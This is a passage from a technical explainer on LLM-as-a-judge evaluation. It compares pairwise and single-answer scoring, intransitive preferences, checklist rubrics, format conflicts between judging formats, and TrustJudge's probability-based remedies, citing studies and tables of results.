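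The formatting experiment with better and worse responses is the strongest evidence that separate scoring is robust, because the judge had to score the better response higher and would have failed by giving everything a 7. When the worse response became more assertive, the separate scores remained accurate but the direct comparisons did not. Separate scoring seems to keep tone from distracting the judge when the judge can check the criterion within one response.

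The MT-Bench result is harder to interpret. These answers had no objective ranking, so a reversal was not necessarily a mistake. The judge's original preference may have been very weak, and a rewrite by o3-mini may have made a clumsy answer easier to read. Tripathi and colleagues didn't test how often real improvements reverse preferences in each format. If correcting a factual error in the losing answer reversed 80% of pairwise preferences but only 20% of those based on scores, single-answer scoring would be about four times less sensitive to every kind of change, including real improvements. If the correction reversed 80% in both formats, single-answer scoring would clearly be better.

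Low sensitivity seems to have been at least part of the explanation, because GPT-4 was among the low-ranked models in the leaderboard experiment when the judges scored answers separately. In the original MT-Bench results from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 averaged 8.99 out of 10 and LLaMA-13B averaged 2.61. GPT-4 itself gave those scores, but the judges' win rates closely matched those from human votes. The ranking from separate scores may have been stable under changes of tone, but it doesn't seem to have been very good.

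In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) also found that comparing responses directly amplifies a judge's preference for long answers and an authoritative tone. Having the judge reason about each response separately before comparing the two reduced this bias on LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial cases pair a correct response with a more appealing wrong one. The method also beat single-answer scoring on MT-Bench, so the comparison does provide useful information. The judge seems to go wrong mainly when it looks for differences before examining each response.

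The size of the effect in current judges is uncertain. Tripathi and colleagues tested four judges, all open models from 2024. They left out GPT models because the models had a strong position bias and the researchers couldn't read their logits.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Pairwise verdicts can also contradict one another. Preferences are transitive if a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If it prefers C to A, the verdicts form a cycle, and no ranking is consistent with all three. Cycles can't occur if each response has one fixed score, because numbers have an order. A judge that decided every comparison by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of all trios on average, so a judge's cycle rate should be compared with that baseline.

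In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares chatbots with a fixed opponent. They set the temperature to zero, ran each comparison twice in each order and averaged the probabilities. They counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% of prompts when the three models being compared differed widely in strength, and on 8.4% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 21% to 23% of prompts for every trio. On more than 96% of prompts, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences changed with the order of the responses, so it was probably judging by position more than quality.

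Most of these violations involve ties, and some are fairly harmless. If a judge favors A over B with a probability of 0.52, B over C with 0.52 and A over C with 0.54, the first two results count as ties and the third as a win. Xu and colleagues count this as non-transitive, although a judge with a consistent ranking would give the same probabilities if the responses differed only slightly in quality. Without the tie band, the violation rate was 0.2% to 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.2% to 2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

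Position bias explains much of the remaining non-transitivity. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the three closest models, its preferences were the same in both orders on 217 prompts, and only one of these was non-transitive. The other 67 violations all came from prompts where the order affected at least one comparison. Averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% compared with choosing an order at random. Xu and colleagues argue that the judge's own reasoning is a second cause, but for these three models the evidence is a single prompt.

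Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason in writing raised the number of prompts with stable preferences from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number with non-transitive preferences from 68 to 153. Giving it a checklist without written reasoning barely changed the non-transitive count (64). When the judge could both reason and declare ties, its preferences became less stable again.

Newer and larger tests report a wide range of violation rates. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of trios formed a cycle, but between a third and half of the documents had at least one, since eight summaries form 56 trios. In the worst case, 30.4% of Mistral Small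 3.1's trios for one document were cycles, more than coin tosses would produce on average.

A judge can produce a cycle without confused reasoning. Suppose it ranks three responses A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity, and C, A, B on brevity, from best to worst. If it prefers whichever response wins on two of the three criteria, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes a similar explanation, in which a model's apparent inconsistency comes from mixing several orderings that are each consistent.

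### Instability in thirteen judges

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sage, a test that measures a judge's consistency without human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different strength. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the differences are much smaller.

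The first measure is the share of pairs that receive conflicting verdicts in the two orders. The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. The table shows five of the 13 judges and a group of 20 graduate students who judged a sample of 50 questions.

| Judge | Unstable pairs, easy | Unstable pairs, hard | Verdicts to change, easy | Verdicts to change, hard |
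|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 2.50 | 7.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% | 4.43 | 7.69 |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.24 | 6.52 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent judge in both versions, but even its verdicts conflicted on a quarter of the hard pairs. Position bias explains only some of these conflicts, because the judges ran at their default temperatures and some verdicts would have changed even if the order had stayed the same.

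The two measures also overlap. Any pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change, because a ranking can't agree with both verdicts. On the easy questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.08 unstable pairs out of 15, which accounts for almost all of its 1.09 changes. On the hard questions, unstable pairs account for at least 3.75 of its 4.08 changes. So most of the apparent failure to form a consistent ranking is instability within single pairs. Some cycles may remain hidden, however, because an unstable pair can be settled in whichever direction fits the ranking.

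The comparison between the models and the students is not quite fair to the students. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that no one would remember an earlier answer. The students' result therefore includes ordinary disagreement between people, while each model was compared only with itself.

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next, perhaps rewarding detail in one comparison and brevity in another. To test this, they had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. Unstable pairs fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would need to change fell by 11.0%. Shifting criteria therefore seem to cause some of the instability, but most of it remained.

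Written reasoning helped most judges on the easy questions. On the hard ones, removing it made weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B much less stable, while a few stronger ones, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed about as stable or improved slightly. Letting several copies of a model debate before judging often made its judgments less stable. With Qwen3-4B, debate raised the share of unstable pairs on the easy questions from 12.9% to 33.4%.

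Across the 13 judges, those with less consistent verdicts also made more errors on questions with known answers. The rank correlation between the error rate and the number of verdicts that would have to change to make a judge consistent was 0.879. A consistency test can therefore help an evaluator rule out bad judges, and a full run of Sage costs less than $7 with an inexpensive model. The test can't show that a judge is good, because a judge that always preferred the longer response would get a nearly perfect score.

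## Rating against a checklist or detailed rubric

When a judge compares two responses directly, its prompt often doesn't specify how much each difference should count. In fine-grained scoring, whoever writes the criteria decides this.

### Four common designs

A rubric that produces one overall score is the design closest to ordinary single-answer scoring. Prometheus, a family of open judge models, specializes in this kind of scoring, applying the user's description of each score level. BiGGen Bench, a benchmark for chatbots, has separate descriptions for every prompt, so the description of a 3 can include mistakes likely on that prompt.

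In FLASK, another benchmark, the judge gives separate scores from 1 to 5 for skills such as factuality, completeness and readability, so a developer can see when a new model is more accurate but harder to read.

A yes/no checklist divides the rating further into smaller judgments. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) replaces a single rating for a quality such as fluency with 20 to 35 questions like "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" The same questions apply to every text. In TICK, a language model instead writes two to eight questions for each prompt, so the questions can refer to what that user asked for.

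In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion points according to its importance, with negative points for things a good answer should avoid.

A checklist can also guide a pairwise verdict. WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, has a checklist of five to ten questions for each task, written by GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. In the pairwise version, the judge reads the checklist and both responses, then decides which response is better. In the single-answer version, the judge reads the checklist and gives one response a score from 1 to 10. No formula computes the verdict from the checklist, so a response that fails more of the questions can still win.

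### From answers to a score

If a program calculates the score from the judge's answers, the usual formula is:

`score = sum(w_i * y_i) / sum(w_i)`

Here y_i is 1 if the response meets item i and 0 if it doesn't, and w_i is the item's weight. With equal weights, the score is the share of items the response meets.

Suppose a user wants an email of under 120 words telling a landlord that the heating stopped on Monday and asking for a repair by Friday.

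| Item | Weight | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that the heating has stopped working | 4 | yes | yes |
| Asks for a repair by Friday | 3 | yes | no |
| Mentions that it stopped on Monday | 2 | no | yes |
| Has fewer than 120 words | 1 | yes | yes |

Email A gets 8 of 10 points, or 80%, and email B gets 7, or 70%. With equal weights, both would get 75%. An item with a negative weight, such as −3 for threatening to withhold rent, would lower the score of an email that made the threat. Negative weights normally don't count toward the denominator, so a perfect email still gets 100%.

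### Why splitting can steady a score

Suppose a checklist has ten equal items, and the judge answers "yes" to each of them in 95% of runs. A single answer has a standard deviation of √(0.95 × 0.05), or about 22 points on a 100-point scale. If the errors are independent, averaging ten answers divides the standard deviation by √10, to about 7 points. The response scores 100 in about 60% of runs, 90 in about 32%, and less in the rest.

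If the errors are fully shared, the judge answers "yes" to everything in 95% of runs and "no" to everything in the other 5%. The score is therefore either 100 or 0, and its standard deviation is still 22 points.

Real judges probably fall somewhere in between. If p is the chance of a "yes", n the number of items and r the correlation between any two answers across runs, the standard deviation is:

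`SD = 100 * sqrt( p(1-p) * (1 + (n-1)r) / n )`

If the correlation between items is r = 0.3, the standard deviation of the score is 13.3 points with ten items and 12.4 with thirty. Adding more items can't bring it below 11.9, so a long list of similar questions gives a score that is hardly steadier than a short list does.

One reason to expect shared errors is the halo effect, where a good overall impression raises the scores on every criterion. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this in essay scoring as the correlation between a rater's scores on different criteria that the essay's quality doesn't explain. The median for 12 LLM judges was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another. The two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. The judges therefore seem no more prone to the effect than people. However, the values depend heavily on the calibration,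 and under a different one the same human raters had values between 0 and 0.26. The measure also describes variation between essays rather than between runs, so these values can't go directly into the formula.

### What splitting cannot repair

Averaging over items reduces only the errors that differ from item to item, so it can't make up for a missing criterion. The email checklist has no item about politeness, so a rude email could get full marks every time.

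Accurate answers from the judge don't correct wrong weights either. For example, a weight of 3 out of 10 for the deadline is too low if the landlord already knows about the heating and the user mainly cares about the deadline.

Overlapping items accidentally give extra weight to whatever they both check. Suppose someone adds the item "Tells the landlord when the problem began", with a weight of 2. This repeats the item about Monday. Email A now gets 8 of 12 points (67%) and email B gets 9 (75%), so the order reverses although neither email has changed.

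A vague checklist item, such as "Is the email effective?", leads the judge back to the overall impression that the checklist was supposed to replace. LLM judges tend to agree more with people when the criteria are concrete. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), the Brazilian model Sabiá graded answers to university entrance exam questions against yes/no criteria. Its kappa with two human reviewers was 0.69 and 0.64, compared with 0.82 between the reviewers, and most of its errors were too lenient. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested five judges on answers to questions about culture. Their agreement with people was 88% of the agreement between people on task quality, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective rubrics.

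The writing guidelines of *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several skills, call for items that are clear, measurable and independent of one another, and that each test one thing. This is hard to achieve. In a worked example from Lee and colleagues, three of the eight questions about whether a chat reply sounds natural ask, in different words, whether its meaning is clear.

### What CheckEval gained

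Lee and colleagues started with qualities that existing benchmarks define. People divided each quality into narrower aspects and wrote three to five seed questions. GPT-4o then added variations and more specific versions, and removed redundant or irrelevant questions. The judge answered the questions in groups at temperature zero, and the score was the share of "yes" answers.

The main comparison was with G-Eval, a widely used prompt containing evaluation steps and a request for a rating. Twelve judges rated news summaries from SummEval from 1 to 5 and chat replies from Topical-Chat mostly from 1 to 3. Both datasets include human ratings of four qualities. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the judges' ratings and the human ratings.

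| Judge | SummEval, rating | SummEval, checklist | Topical-Chat, rating | Topical-Chat, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Small | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
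| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

On average, the checklist raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.48 on SummEval and from 0.48 to 0.55 on Topical-Chat. On a third dataset, QAGS, which tests whether summaries are factually consistent with their source, the checklist did better for 9 of the 12 judges. Judges that had done badly with ratings gained the most. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large, which were already good, gained little.

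Most of the benefit came from a few questions. The seed questions alone gave an average correlation of 0.46 on SummEval, compared with 0.48 for the full lists. One would expect this if similar questions share their errors.

More strikingly, agreement among all 12 judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.09 to 0.48 on SummEval and from 0.06 to 0.45 on Topical-Chat. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for more than two raters, rose less, from 0.19 to 0.48 on SummEval and from 0.34 to 0.45 on Topical-Chat. The two statistics usually give similar values, so the very low alphas are hard to explain, and kappa is probably the more reliable measure. The yes/no format accounts for part of the gain. When Lee and colleagues converted the ratings to two levels, kappa rose to 0.28 on SummEval and about 0.39 on Topical-Chat.

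Newer judges may have less to gain from a checklist. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used the G-Eval prompts on SummEval with five recent judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and found an alpha of 0.541 without yes/no questions. The samples and judges differ from those in the earlier experiment, but ordinary ratings don't have to be as inconsistent as they were there.

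Checklist scores may also measure something slightly different from ratings. When three people applied the checklist to 20 summaries, their scores correlated at 0.69 with the original human ratings and at 0.72 to 0.73 with the checklist scores of three large judges. Lee and colleagues noticed, for example, that SummEval defines fluency largely by grammar and formatting, while its annotators often rated general readability. Checklist scores also ranked the worst chat replies poorly on their use of the supplied facts, because nearly every checklist answer was "no".

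### When a checklist makes no difference

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, questioned whether judges need checklists. Their eight judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The judges compared 885 pairs from LLMBar and individually rated 250 responses from InFoBench, a benchmark of detailed instructions, from 1 to 5.

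GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways. Some differed in length, some included details of the expected answer, and one set used TICK's prompt. The judge answered the checklist questions and then gave its own final verdict. Without a checklist, it wrote its reasons before its verdict. The researchers ran every evaluation ten times, then took the majority vote for pairs and the average for scores.

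The study also tested using a checklist only when the ten verdicts without one disagreed. In pairwise comparison, this selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. Using no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges. In single-answer scoring, selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations. No method of writing checklists was consistently best.

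The checklist probably helps with pairs because it focuses the judge on the instructions rather than on the appeal of LLMBar's wrong responses.

Differences between the two experiments may explain why the single-answer result seems to contradict *CheckEval*. Averaging ten runs already removes much of the random variation that a checklist could reduce. Furuhashi and colleagues also let the judge choose the final score, so a response could pass every item and still get a 3. The human labels were noisy too, as the experts' ratings had a correlation of only 0.353 on the easier InFoBench tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones. A modest improvement would be hard to detect in 250 responses with such labels.

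### Overall scores against itemized scores in 2026

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared the two approaches on essays and on the same InFoBench responses. On InFoBench, GPT-4o's overall scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.536 with the experts'. Its yes/no answers, each from a separate call, had a tau of 0.464 with the experts'. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 0.470 and 0.445. Each approach had its own human labels, so the comparison isn't quite direct, but it gives no sign that splitting improves agreement.

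The essay results depended on the assignment. On one, GPT-4o's tau was 0.437 for the overall score and between 0.362 and 0.497 for five criteria judged separately. On the other two, tau was higher for the overall score (0.695 and 0.629) than for any separately judged criterion. Huynh and colleagues suggest that judging criteria separately helps more when the overall rubric is complicated, as it was for the first assignment.

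Splitting looks better for getting different judges to produce the same ranking. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4 evaluate 16 models on 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese. With overall scores from 1 to 10, the two judges that differed most gave only 7 of the 16 models the same rank. With yes/no items, they agreed on 14, and on all 16 after the researchers filtered out about a third of the items. The overall scoring followed WildBench's method, in which the judge also reads a checklist, which suggests that the improvement came from calculating the score from the answers, not just from showing the judge the criteria.

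But the rankings were already very similar, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.986 for overall scores and 0.998 for unfiltered items. The researchers also used the same judges' verdicts on the same 16 models to choose which items to remove. One filter removed items that the two best models failed and the worst passed, which favors the existing order.

Filtering also increased the average gap between neighboring models by 47%, but mostly because the scores were computed over fewer items. Removing items that every model passes or fails widens the gaps without adding information. If all 4,512 removed items had been of this kind, the gaps would have grown by 54%.

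The experiment had no human labels, so it can't show whether the shared ranking was right. Neither Huynh and colleagues nor Malaquias Junior and colleagues included pairwise comparison, so their results don't show whether a checklist score works better than a direct choice between two responses.

### Who writes the criteria

Experts can include requirements that a general-purpose model might miss, but writing a new checklist for every prompt takes a lot of their time. Language models write checklists with little human effort, and *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software library, offers ten ready-made configurations of published methods.

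Checklist items generated by a model often resemble those written by people. Furuhashi and colleagues compared 116 human-written items for InFoBench with 158 from GPT-4o and found that more than half had a counterpart in the other list. Items that only people had written tended to concern the format of the output, while those that only GPT-4o had written often covered useful points that the prompt didn't mention.

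A sensible checklist item can still reduce a judge's agreement with human raters. The researchers removed items one at a time, with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, and reviewed a sample of those whose removal improved agreement with the human scores. More than 85% of the sampled items seemed usable. The human raters may not have rewarded what those items check.

Lee and colleagues kept people involved because fully automatic checklists often departed from the benchmark's definitions, for example by mixing coherence with fluency. Adding examples can also help, but not for every judge. When Huynh and colleagues added examples and extra context for scoring word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o's tau rose from 0.452 to 0.554, but Llama's fell from 0.547 to 0.507.

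Han and Kim tested whether they could improve a rubric by rewriting the criteria on which their five judges disagreed most, which can be identified without human labels. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote these criteria using the judges' explanations and, where available, examples of clear passes and failures. On SummEval, alpha between the judges rose by 0.069, but agreement with human experts changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chat replies, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard the researchers had set in advance. The rewriting apparently led the judges to a shared interpretation that was no closer to the human one.

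A model that writes the criteria can build its own preferences into them. In *Prosa*, GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria after seeing three reference responses, including one of its own. It was also one of the 16 models evaluated. If the criteria favored its style, all three judges would reward that style, and agreement among them would not reveal the bias.

### One call or many

An evaluator can put the whole checklist in one prompt or make a separate call for each item. Separate calls should reduce halo effects, because the judge can't see its earlier answers. On InFoBench, Huynh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's tau was 0.464 with separate calls and 0.167 with a single call, while Llama's was 0.445 and 0.166. In the single call, both judges leaned heavily toward "yes".

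On the essays, Llama did significantly better with separate calls on 11 of 13 criteria and never significantly worse. GPT-4o did better with separate calls on six criteria and with a single call on four. Lee and colleagues found no noticeable difference in a pilot test and chose grouped questions to save money.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how much a judge's verdict on one criterion depends on the other criteria in the prompt. On HealthBench, with up to ten criteria per conversation, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict with and without the other criteria for 88.7% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 73.3% and 8%.

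Repeated runs reproduced at least 98% of the verdicts, so random variation doesn't explain the changes. Some of the changed verdicts may still have been near ties, which aren't visible under greedy decoding until the prompt changes. The comparison doesn't show which setup is more accurate.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of 12 judges, found that they scored higher with a single call than with separate calls. When the judges wrote reasons for their verdicts, separate calls scored 3.0 points lower on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each type of verdict equal weight. Without reasons, the difference was 0.2 points. Written reasons raised the average score in single calls by 1.4 points, but much of that gain came from three judges that had often returned unusable verdicts, and six of the other nine scored lower with reasons.

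These results don't favor one setup for every judge, so it makes sense to try both on a sample with human labels. Separate calls cost more, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) notes that the cost rises far less than the number of calls. The paper compares the setups on 5,003 verdicts with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, along with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text.

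In both setups, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven datasets that used graded scales. For example, when each criterion had its own call, the average weighted kappa on a set of student essays was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and the human labels. Separate calls therefore did not stop the judges from making the same mistakes.

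## Why the same judge contradicts itself across formats

Suppose a user asks for a bedtime story under 200 words. Response A is plain and 180 words long, and the judge gives it 4 out of 5. Response B is livelier but 260 words long, and in a separate call the same judge gives it 3 for breaking the limit. When the judge sees both stories side by side, it picks B. This is a format conflict, in which a judge's pairwise verdict doesn't match its single-answer scores.

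### Counting the conflicts

Wang and colleagues measure the problem with the conflict ratio, which is the share of pairs on which the two formats disagree. With S_A and S_B for the two scores, a pair counts as a conflict in any of these cases:

`S_A > S_B, but A does not win the comparison`

`S_A < S_B, but B does not win the comparison`

`S_A = S_B, but the comparison has a winner`

The bedtime stories are an outright reversal, but a pair also counts as a conflict if one format gives a tie and the other a winner. A coarse scale raises the conflict ratio by itself because it makes more scores equal. If a judge scored every response 3, its conflict ratio would be the share of pairs in which it named a winner in pairwise comparison, even if it always named the right one.

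Wang and colleagues don't report how many of their conflicts are reversals, but Bansal, Dang and Grover give a breakdown for an older experiment in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023). They had GPT-3.5-Turbo and human annotators rate responses from 1 to 7 and separately compare them in pairs, with ties allowed. The results cover 42,000 pairs for the model and 500 for the human annotators.

| Result | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People |
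|---|---|---|
| Both formats agree | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Equal scores, pairwise winner | 29.7% | 27.5% |
| Unequal scores, pairwise tie | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

In about 85% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's conflicts, it declared a tie in one format and a winner in the other. But even when it picked a winner in both formats, it picked opposite ones 38% of the time. Its verdicts matched on 42% of all pairs, only slightly more than the 38% or so expected by chance given how often it used each verdict.

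These pairs were unusually hard to judge. All the responses came from one small model, Alpaca-7B, and GPT-3.5-Turbo rated most of them 5 or 6. Bansal and colleagues also found that the responses in conflicting pairs were closer in quality than those in consistent pairs.

### TrustJudge's two remedies

Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of responses, written by models as weak as Alpaca-13B and as strong as GPT-4o. They built 10,800 response pairs from the MT-Bench questions and Arena-Hard prompts. In the baseline, the judge gave each response a whole-number score from 1 to 5. For pairwise comparison, it judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted differing verdicts as a tie.

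TrustJudge replaces the single score with an expected score, the average of all possible scores weighted by their probabilities. In one example, a judge reading a travel post about Hawaii assigns a probability of 62% to a score of 3 and 38% to a score of 4. The most likely score is 3, but the expected score is 3.38. A weaker post with probabilities of 95% and 5% would also get a 3, but its expected score would be 3.05. TrustJudge also has the judge score on a 100-point scale, then converts the scores back to the original scale.

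For comparisons, TrustJudge adds up the probability of each outcome over the two orders:

`total(A wins) = P(A wins | A shown first) + P(A wins | B shown first)`

TrustJudge adds each verdict's probabilities across the two presentation orders and picks the verdict with the largest total. Suppose the probabilities for A, B and a tie are 64%, 24% and 12% when A comes first, and 40%, 50% and 10% when B does. The most likely verdict is A in the first order and B in the second, so the baseline declares a tie. The totals are 1.04 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.22 for a tie, so TrustJudge declares A the winner.

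The table also includes a simpler expected score in the style of G-Eval. It weights the scores by their probabilities but doesn't correct for the probability the judge gives to non-score tokens. The last two columns show how many sets of five responses contained at least one violation of transitivity. Five responses form ten trios, so these figures are much higher than a rate per trio would be.

| Judge | Conflicts, baseline | Conflicts, G-Eval style | Conflicts, TrustJudge | Violations, baseline | Violations, TrustJudge |
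|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

The simpler expected score achieved between 74% and 95% of TrustJudge's reduction in conflicts. For Llama-3.1-70B, using an expected score on the 5-point scale lowered the conflict ratio to 17.1%, and using a 100-point scale without expected scores lowered it to 17.9%. Using both lowered it to 14.9%. This drop was much smaller than the two separate drops added together, probably because both methods recover the same differences that are lost when scores are whole numbers from 1 to 5.

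The improvement was smaller and less regular in a test of three small judges on 120 prompts. The average conflict ratio fell from 23.3% to 20.6%, but Qwen2.5-7B's ratio on writing prompts rose from 21.0% to 30.0%. Conflicts also persisted when Llama-3.1-70B judged factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately on 120 Arena-Hard prompts, with an average ratio of 52.2% for the baseline and 41.5% for TrustJudge.

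The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had the worst ratio, at 58.8% in the baseline and 49.3% with TrustJudge. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. This is one small model, so the result may not apply to the much stronger reasoning models evaluators use today.

### How much comes from breaking ties

Wang and colleagues attribute most of the transitivity violations to ties. In a typical case, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Breaking both ties by coin toss would remove three quarters of these violations, because a cycle would result only if B beat A and C beat B. It would also create some cycles among trios in which all three pairs had tied. TrustJudge reduced the share of sets with violations by 68% to 77%, but this doesn't show that it breaks ties in the right direction, since random tie-breaking can also remove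 many violations.

Ties could also explain most of the fall in format conflicts. Llama-3.1-70B's conflict ratio fell by 8.4 points from a baseline of 23.3%. Breaking tied scores at random removes half of the conflicts they cause, so it could produce this drop if about 17% of the pairs had equal scores but a pairwise winner, and few pairs tied in both formats. The baseline is high enough for this to be possible, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

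Less random variation may also explain some of the fall. Wang and colleagues ran the judges at a temperature of 1, so a sampled score for the Hawaii post would be a 3 on some runs and a 4 on others. This can cause a conflict even if the judge applies the same standard in both formats. Comparing two runs of single-answer scoring would show how many conflicts arise this way.

TrustJudge reduced conflicts more clearly than it improved accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared each method's scores with human-verified reference scores. TrustJudge's score was closer than the baseline's in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge and scale, where 50% would mean no difference. Its pairwise verdicts matched the reference 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points more often, but this measure counts a tie as wrong whenever the reference has a winner, so breaking ties at random would also raise the match rate.

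A training experiment gives better evidence that the finer scores contain real information. Wang and colleagues trained two small models on preferences derived from a judge's scores, then had GPT-4o judge them on AlpacaEval. Using expected scores on a 100-point scale instead of plain 5-point scores raised the win rate from 20.9% to 24.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 15.1% to 18.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Where the formats separate inside a model

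Better use of the probabilities reduces conflicts but doesn't explain where they begin. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for their source inside five open models. In the paper's opening example, Gemma-3-12B rates the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answers "No" when asked whether the same descriptions are similar. The conflict is mild, since 3 is the middle of the scale.

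The researchers traced which parts of each model produce a rating. They built pairs of prompts with the same wording and length but opposite correct judgments, such as one with a grammatical sentence and one with an ungrammatical sentence. To estimate how much each connection between two components contributes to the difference in rating, they multiplied the difference in its signal between the two prompts by how sensitive the rating was to that signal.

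They then ran the model on one prompt while setting the strongest connections to the values they had on the other prompt. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, changing at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating. Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections for the grammar task, so only a very small share of them matters.

The researchers then traced the same items with a yes/no or category question instead of a rating. They call the parts that both formats use the Latent Evaluator, and the parts specific to one format Task Formatters. Of the 17 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) they analyzed for the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, three belonged to both formats, nine only to ratings and five only to category labels. The Latent Evaluator sits mainly in the middle and later layers, and the Task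 Formatters turn its result into a number or a word near the end.

Disabling more and more of the shared connections eventually made the ratings collapse. To check whether this was just general damage, the researchers tested the models' factual knowledge with the shared components switched off. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48% with the shared components off, and to 20% with an equally large random set off. For Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell from 88% to 85% with the shared components off and to 63% with random ones off. On Gemma-3-27B, neither change did much damage, so the comparison provides little evidence about that model.

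### Moving a judgment from one format to another

If the shared part holds a judgment that doesn't depend on the format, researchers should be able to move that judgment between formats. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the shared part's activity while the model rated a good item, then inserted that activity while the model answered a category question about a bad one. The table shows how often the answer changed from negative to positive. An asterisk marks results from 26 pairs or fewer.

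| Model | Grammar | Logic | Similarity | Sentiment | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%* | 99% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92%* | 4% | 5% | 31% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25%* | 4% | not reported | 0% | 22%* |
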